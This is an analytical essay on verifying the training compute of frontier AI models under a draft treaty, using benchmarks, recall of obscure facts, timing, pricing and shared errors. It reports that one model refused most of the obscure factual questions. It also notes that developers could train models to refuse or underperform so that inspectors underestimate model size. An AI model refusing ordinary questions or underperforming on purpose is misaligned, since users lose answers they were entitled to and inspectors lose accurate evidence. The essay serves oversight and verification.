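The company's own announcements gave a better clue. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Google's parent Alphabet disclosed in July 2026 that it was pre-training Gemini 4 and called the run its most ambitious yet. Google had no treaty to comply with and good commercial reasons to advertise the size of its run, whereas a developer with a covert surplus of compute would not disclose it.

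Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that by the end of November, Google was instead attributing Gemini's advances to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop their successors. AI agents already controlled part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models.

The two explanations may not conflict, since they may refer to different models or to different parts of the work. But an inspector who accepted the October account would attribute the high score to compute, while one who accepted the November account would attribute much of Google's progress to better methods. Google has the records of every run and could, in principle, retrain a small version of Argon with the old methods to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, but an outsider with only the scores can't separate them.

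### Grounds for an inspection

A probability of 28% is far too low to accuse a state of breaking a treaty, but it may be high enough to justify further investigation, since more than one in four cases at that level would involve a real surplus. Inspectors could ask for the records of the training run, which would be much better evidence of the compute used than further tests of the model.

The draft treaty has a procedure that could be used this way. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post from MIRI, which proposed the treaty, describes challenge inspections, in which the United States or China could inspect a specific site because a party suspects a secret training operation. The post focuses on developers that spread a run over tens of thousands of small groups of chips, each below the size that requires registration. Evidence found at one site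 might link that site to the rest of the network.

A surprising score would only partly support a request for an inspection, because it points to a developer but not to a particular building, and inspectors would need other intelligence to choose a site. Inspections prompted by scores would also fall most often on honest developers with unusually efficient methods, who have the most valuable secrets to lose.

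An ordinary score is a much weaker reason to call off an inspection than a surprising score is to start one. If a model scores exactly as predicted from its declared compute, the same calculation as before lowers a 10% suspicion of a threefold surplus only to 8%, and a 10% suspicion of a tenfold surplus to 3%. The drop to 3% would be reassuring if the inspector could be sure that the developer had released its best model and that the evaluation had measured its full capability. But a developer that releases a compliant model and keeps a larger one secret will produce the same score as an honest developer, so a 10% suspicion of a secret model should stay at 10%.

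## What other observations of a model add

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to a rival's training compute mainly because better methods raise scores too. An outsider can also observe how many obscure facts a model gets right, how fast it answers, what it costs to use and which mistakes it makes. Most of these observations are evidence of the model's size, N, which is one of the two factors in the 6ND estimate of compute.

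### Obscure facts

A model can't work out the year a provincial museum opened the way it can work out the answer to an algebra problem, so it has to have stored the year. If any of 500 years is equally plausible, the answer takes about 9 bits of storage. *Physics of Language Models* reports that models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so the fact would take up four or five parameters, however good the training method.

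*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, April 2026) describes a test built on this idea, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some of the hardest ask for the research field of a little-cited computer scientist and one paper or system connected with them. In a later revision, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, because larger models remember facts that appear less often in the training text.

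Li then left out each model in turn and estimated its size from a line fitted to the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

Factual recall hardly depends on a model's release date, which is the most important result for an inspector. At a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month as methods improved, while factual recall rose by 0.13 points a month, which Li could not distinguish from no change.

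Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, complicate the estimate. They seem to store facts across all their parameters, since total size explained 67% of the variation in their recall and active size only 41%. But their training compute depends on the number of active parameters. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next activates 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters, or 1 in 27, while a version of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 activates 47 billion of its 300 billion, or about 1 in 6. Two models with the same total size and training text could therefore differ fourfold in compute.

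A model may also know a fact without giving it. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's test, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. On Li's line, that gap would imply that the newer model is more than 20 times smaller. But Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for its predecessor, and Li attributes most of the gap to these refusals. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) likewise found that frontier models encode nearly all facts but struggle to recall many of them. A developer could make its model look smaller by training it to answer "I don't know" more often.

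The first version of the paper drew criticism within weeks. It subtracted marks for wrong answers, but its code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to its text. This floor raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and so flattened the line and inflated the estimates for large models. When two outside critics removed the floor and 131 ambiguous or wrong questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. They still thought the basic idea was sound, and their checks still showed that recall doesn't improve over time. Li's revision credits them, drops the penalty for wrong answers and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The scoring rule alone can evidently change an estimate severalfold.

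### Famous texts and response times

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates model size using famous texts instead of obscure facts. Models supplied the next word in passages from 37 works, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible, that nearly every large training set contains. For 19 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For 16 mixture-of-experts models, the method gave only lower bounds, between 11% and 86% of the true size.

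The two methods give very different figures for some closed models. The table shows them in billions of parameters. The GPT-4o figure in Li's column is calculated from that model's score of 65.4%.

| Model | Li's estimate | Nikolić's estimate | Nikolić's lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,200 | 122 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning | 1,300 | 866 | 433 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,100 | 163 | 111 |
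| GPT-4o | 390 | 139 | 111 |

Nikolić relies only on the lower bounds, because closed models may be mixtures of experts. Li's estimates are all above those bounds, but the central estimates for GPT-4.1 differ 18-fold, and only one method estimates it to be larger than Opus 4.6.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's size without testing its knowledge. A model calculates the probabilities of all possible next tokens from a list of internal numbers. The length of this list, called the model's width, limits how many independent ways the probabilities can vary across prompts, so the paper estimates the width from this variation. It estimates the number of layers from how the wait for the first token grows with the length of the prompt. The width and the number of layers together give an approximate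 parameter count.

For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average error in that count was about 53% with the true width and 65% with the estimated one. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters. The method needed a median of 400 billion tokens per model. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks model prices, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, so a test with that many tokens would cost at least $3 million.

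The timing step assumes that the wait grows with the square of the prompt's length. In 2026 Epoch AI measured this on commercial models and found clear upward curves for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models but almost a straight line for Claude Sonnet 5, probably because Anthropic uses a form of attention that needs less compute. Estimating Sonnet 5's number of layers from the curve would therefore give a figure that is far too low.

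### Price and speed

To generate each token, chips have to read a model's active parameters from memory, so a smaller model can run faster and more cheaply. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used this relationship to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30. Using a model of the cost of serving on Nvidia's H200 chips, Erdil put GPT-4o at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 200 billion parameters, and warned that the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. This estimate lies between Nikolić's and the one from Li's line, which mildly supports all three.

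A model's price depends on much besides its size. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* found that companies charge substantially different prices for serving the same open model. According to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, open models cost 90% less than closed ones of comparable intelligence, and they are unlikely to all be ten times smaller. Willison notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same list prices, each 20% below its predecessor's, which may reflect competition more than any similarity in size.

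Speed depends on the hardware as well as the model. The post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* argues that the first Claude Opus 4 models were slow and expensive because Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra servers weren't yet available. If so, it would be wrong to infer from the later gains in speed and price that the model had become smaller. An inspector who knew the hardware and the operator's costs could judge size more accurately, but a developer with something to hide can set any price and slow its answers down.

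### Why size is not compute

A perfect estimate of size would still leave the amount of training text unknown. Suppose two dense models each have 10 billion parameters. One developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found makes best use of a fixed amount of compute. The other trains on 2,000:

6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^11) = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

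The models are the same size, but one used 100 times as much compute as the other and exceeds the draft treaty's cap. Both models' ratios of training tokens to parameters are plausible. If Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same text as the 405-billion one, it used about 1,950 tokens per parameter for the small model and 39 for the large one. Developers train small models on so much text because, as Erdil explains, a smaller model is cheaper to serve to millions of users.

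Errors in a model's estimated size also grow when an inspector converts size to compute. If the model has N parameters and was trained on r tokens per parameter, the compute estimate is 6rN². Even if the inspector knows r exactly, a 3.2-fold error in N becomes a 10-fold error in compute.

A model's parameter count doesn't reflect the compute used for reinforcement learning after pre-training or for experiments. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, including experiments, although GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

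A model's size can still contradict some declarations. A developer that stayed within the cap of 10^24 FLOP could train a dense model of 300 billion parameters on at most 560 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. If such a model did well on hard tests, an inspector would have good reason to doubt the declaration. But if the model activated only 1 in 27 of its parameters for each token, the cap would allow 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

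### Whether the errors are independent

Combining a size estimate with a benchmark score helps most when their errors are independent. They aren't independent when a small model is trained heavily, because both methods then underestimate compute. From size alone, an inspector who assumes a typical 200 tokens per parameter would estimate that the second 10-billion-parameter model above used a tenth of its true compute. The score would also give an underestimate, because extra text improves a small model less and less. Under the earlier loss formula with exponents of 0.3, and assuming that the shortages of parameters and data contribute equally to the loss at 20 tokens per parameter, the model performs like one trained at 200 tokens per parameter with a third of its compute.

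An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Earlier, the minimum detectable ratio was 37 for a single model compared with the trend when the inspector knew the developer's usual efficiency. Suppose the inspector adds a second estimate based on size, for a dense model, with a 90% range of 20 to 2,000 tokens per parameter, and weights the two to minimise the error:

| Evidence added to the benchmark score | Minimum detectable ratio, independent errors | Minimum detectable ratio, errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
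| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37 | 37 |
| Size from factual recall | 19 | 33 |
| Exact size | 12 | 22 |

Factual recall adds almost nothing if the errors are correlated. The true correlation is unknown, and 0.5 is only a guess, but there are two reasons to expect some correlation. A cautious model may refuse both obscure questions and ordinary test questions, and Li and Nikolić calibrated their methods on some of the same open models.

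Li suggests combining recall with evidence from price and speed. The errors in these measures should be less closely related, since refusals don't affect speed and markups don't affect recall. Combining them would improve the estimate of a model's size, but even knowing the exact size would leave the smallest detectable ratio of training compute at 12 or more.

Epoch AI already combines different kinds of evidence when it estimates compute from benchmarks. For leading models of 2024, it fitted its curves only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Where it can, it also uses what it knows about the developer's computing resources. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in a database, but it wouldn't work against a developer that hides its chips.

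### Shared mistakes

When two models give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, that is much stronger evidence of a connection between them than when both know the right answer, which they may have learned from the same web pages. Li took questions from the fifth and sixth tiers that both models in a pair got wrong without refusing, and counted how often their answers matched. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave matching answers 56% of the time, while the median for pairs of models from different companies was zero.

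Li treats a match of 30% or more as a sign that two models have the same weights, and a match of 10 to 30% as a sign that one descends from the other or that both share an ancestor. DeepSeek's V3 and V3.1 matched on 23%, which is consistent with continued training of one model. An inspector adding up a developer's compute could then count the original pre-training run once instead of twice.

These comparisons often use few questions. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 matched on 9% of 33 shared errors, and Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on none of 15, so Li classifies each as a separate training run. A competing guess, from the post about Opus prices, is that Opus 4.8 still uses the same pre-training as Opus 4.0, and only Anthropic could settle the matter.

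Similar mistakes can also suggest distillation between companies, though they don't show which model learned from the other. GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer to 38% of the 21 questions they both got wrong. With so few questions, the true rate could be about 20 to 60%. Li also searched some 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, so a few high figures could easily be chance. ERNIE 4.5 matched models from four other companies 36 to 50% of the time, which Li reads as a sign that it was trained on outputs from several models.

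### What a cooperative developer could provide

Inspectors with access to the weights could determine a model's size by counting its total and active parameters, as anyone can already do with an open model. They could also run the model on their own computers, where the developer couldn't see the questions or adjust the answers. Li's software can produce a new set of obscure questions in a few hours, so a developer would gain little by training on the old ones. But a developer can still train the model to refuse or underperform before handing it over, and Li lists recovering suppressed knowledge as an open problem.

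Once inspectors know a model's size, they could in principle estimate the amount of training data from its loss on new text. They would need the model as it was before chat training, and would solve the loss formula for D, the number of training tokens. The estimate is very sensitive to the formula's constants. If limited data contributes 0.1 to the loss, overestimating the unavoidable loss by 0.02, about 1% of its value, doubles the estimate of D. Developers fit these constants for their own models, but nobody appears to have used them to check a rival's declared compute.

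A reference model would address the largest source of error, the developer's unknown efficiency. The developer would train a smaller model with the same recipe while inspectors counted the operations. If the suspect model then scored 9.2 ECI points higher than the reference, the range of slopes found in the Llama families would imply that it used 7 to 25 times as much compute. A gap of 18.4 points would widen the range to 47 to 610 times, so the reference model should be as large as practical. Two or three reference models of different sizes would be better still, because they would also show the recipe's own slope. For a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, training a reference model with a tenth of the compute would take about a day on 10,000 H100 chips.

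This is still only a proposal, and a dishonest developer could exploit it. To make its recipe look so efficient that a high score seems to need little compute, the developer could secretly train the reference model on outputs from its strongest model. Inspectors would have to check the training text as well as count the operations. They could also compare the wrong answers of the reference and suspect models, since a high rate of matches might reveal the distillation. But nobody appears to have measured how often two models trained on the same text without distillation make the same mistakes.
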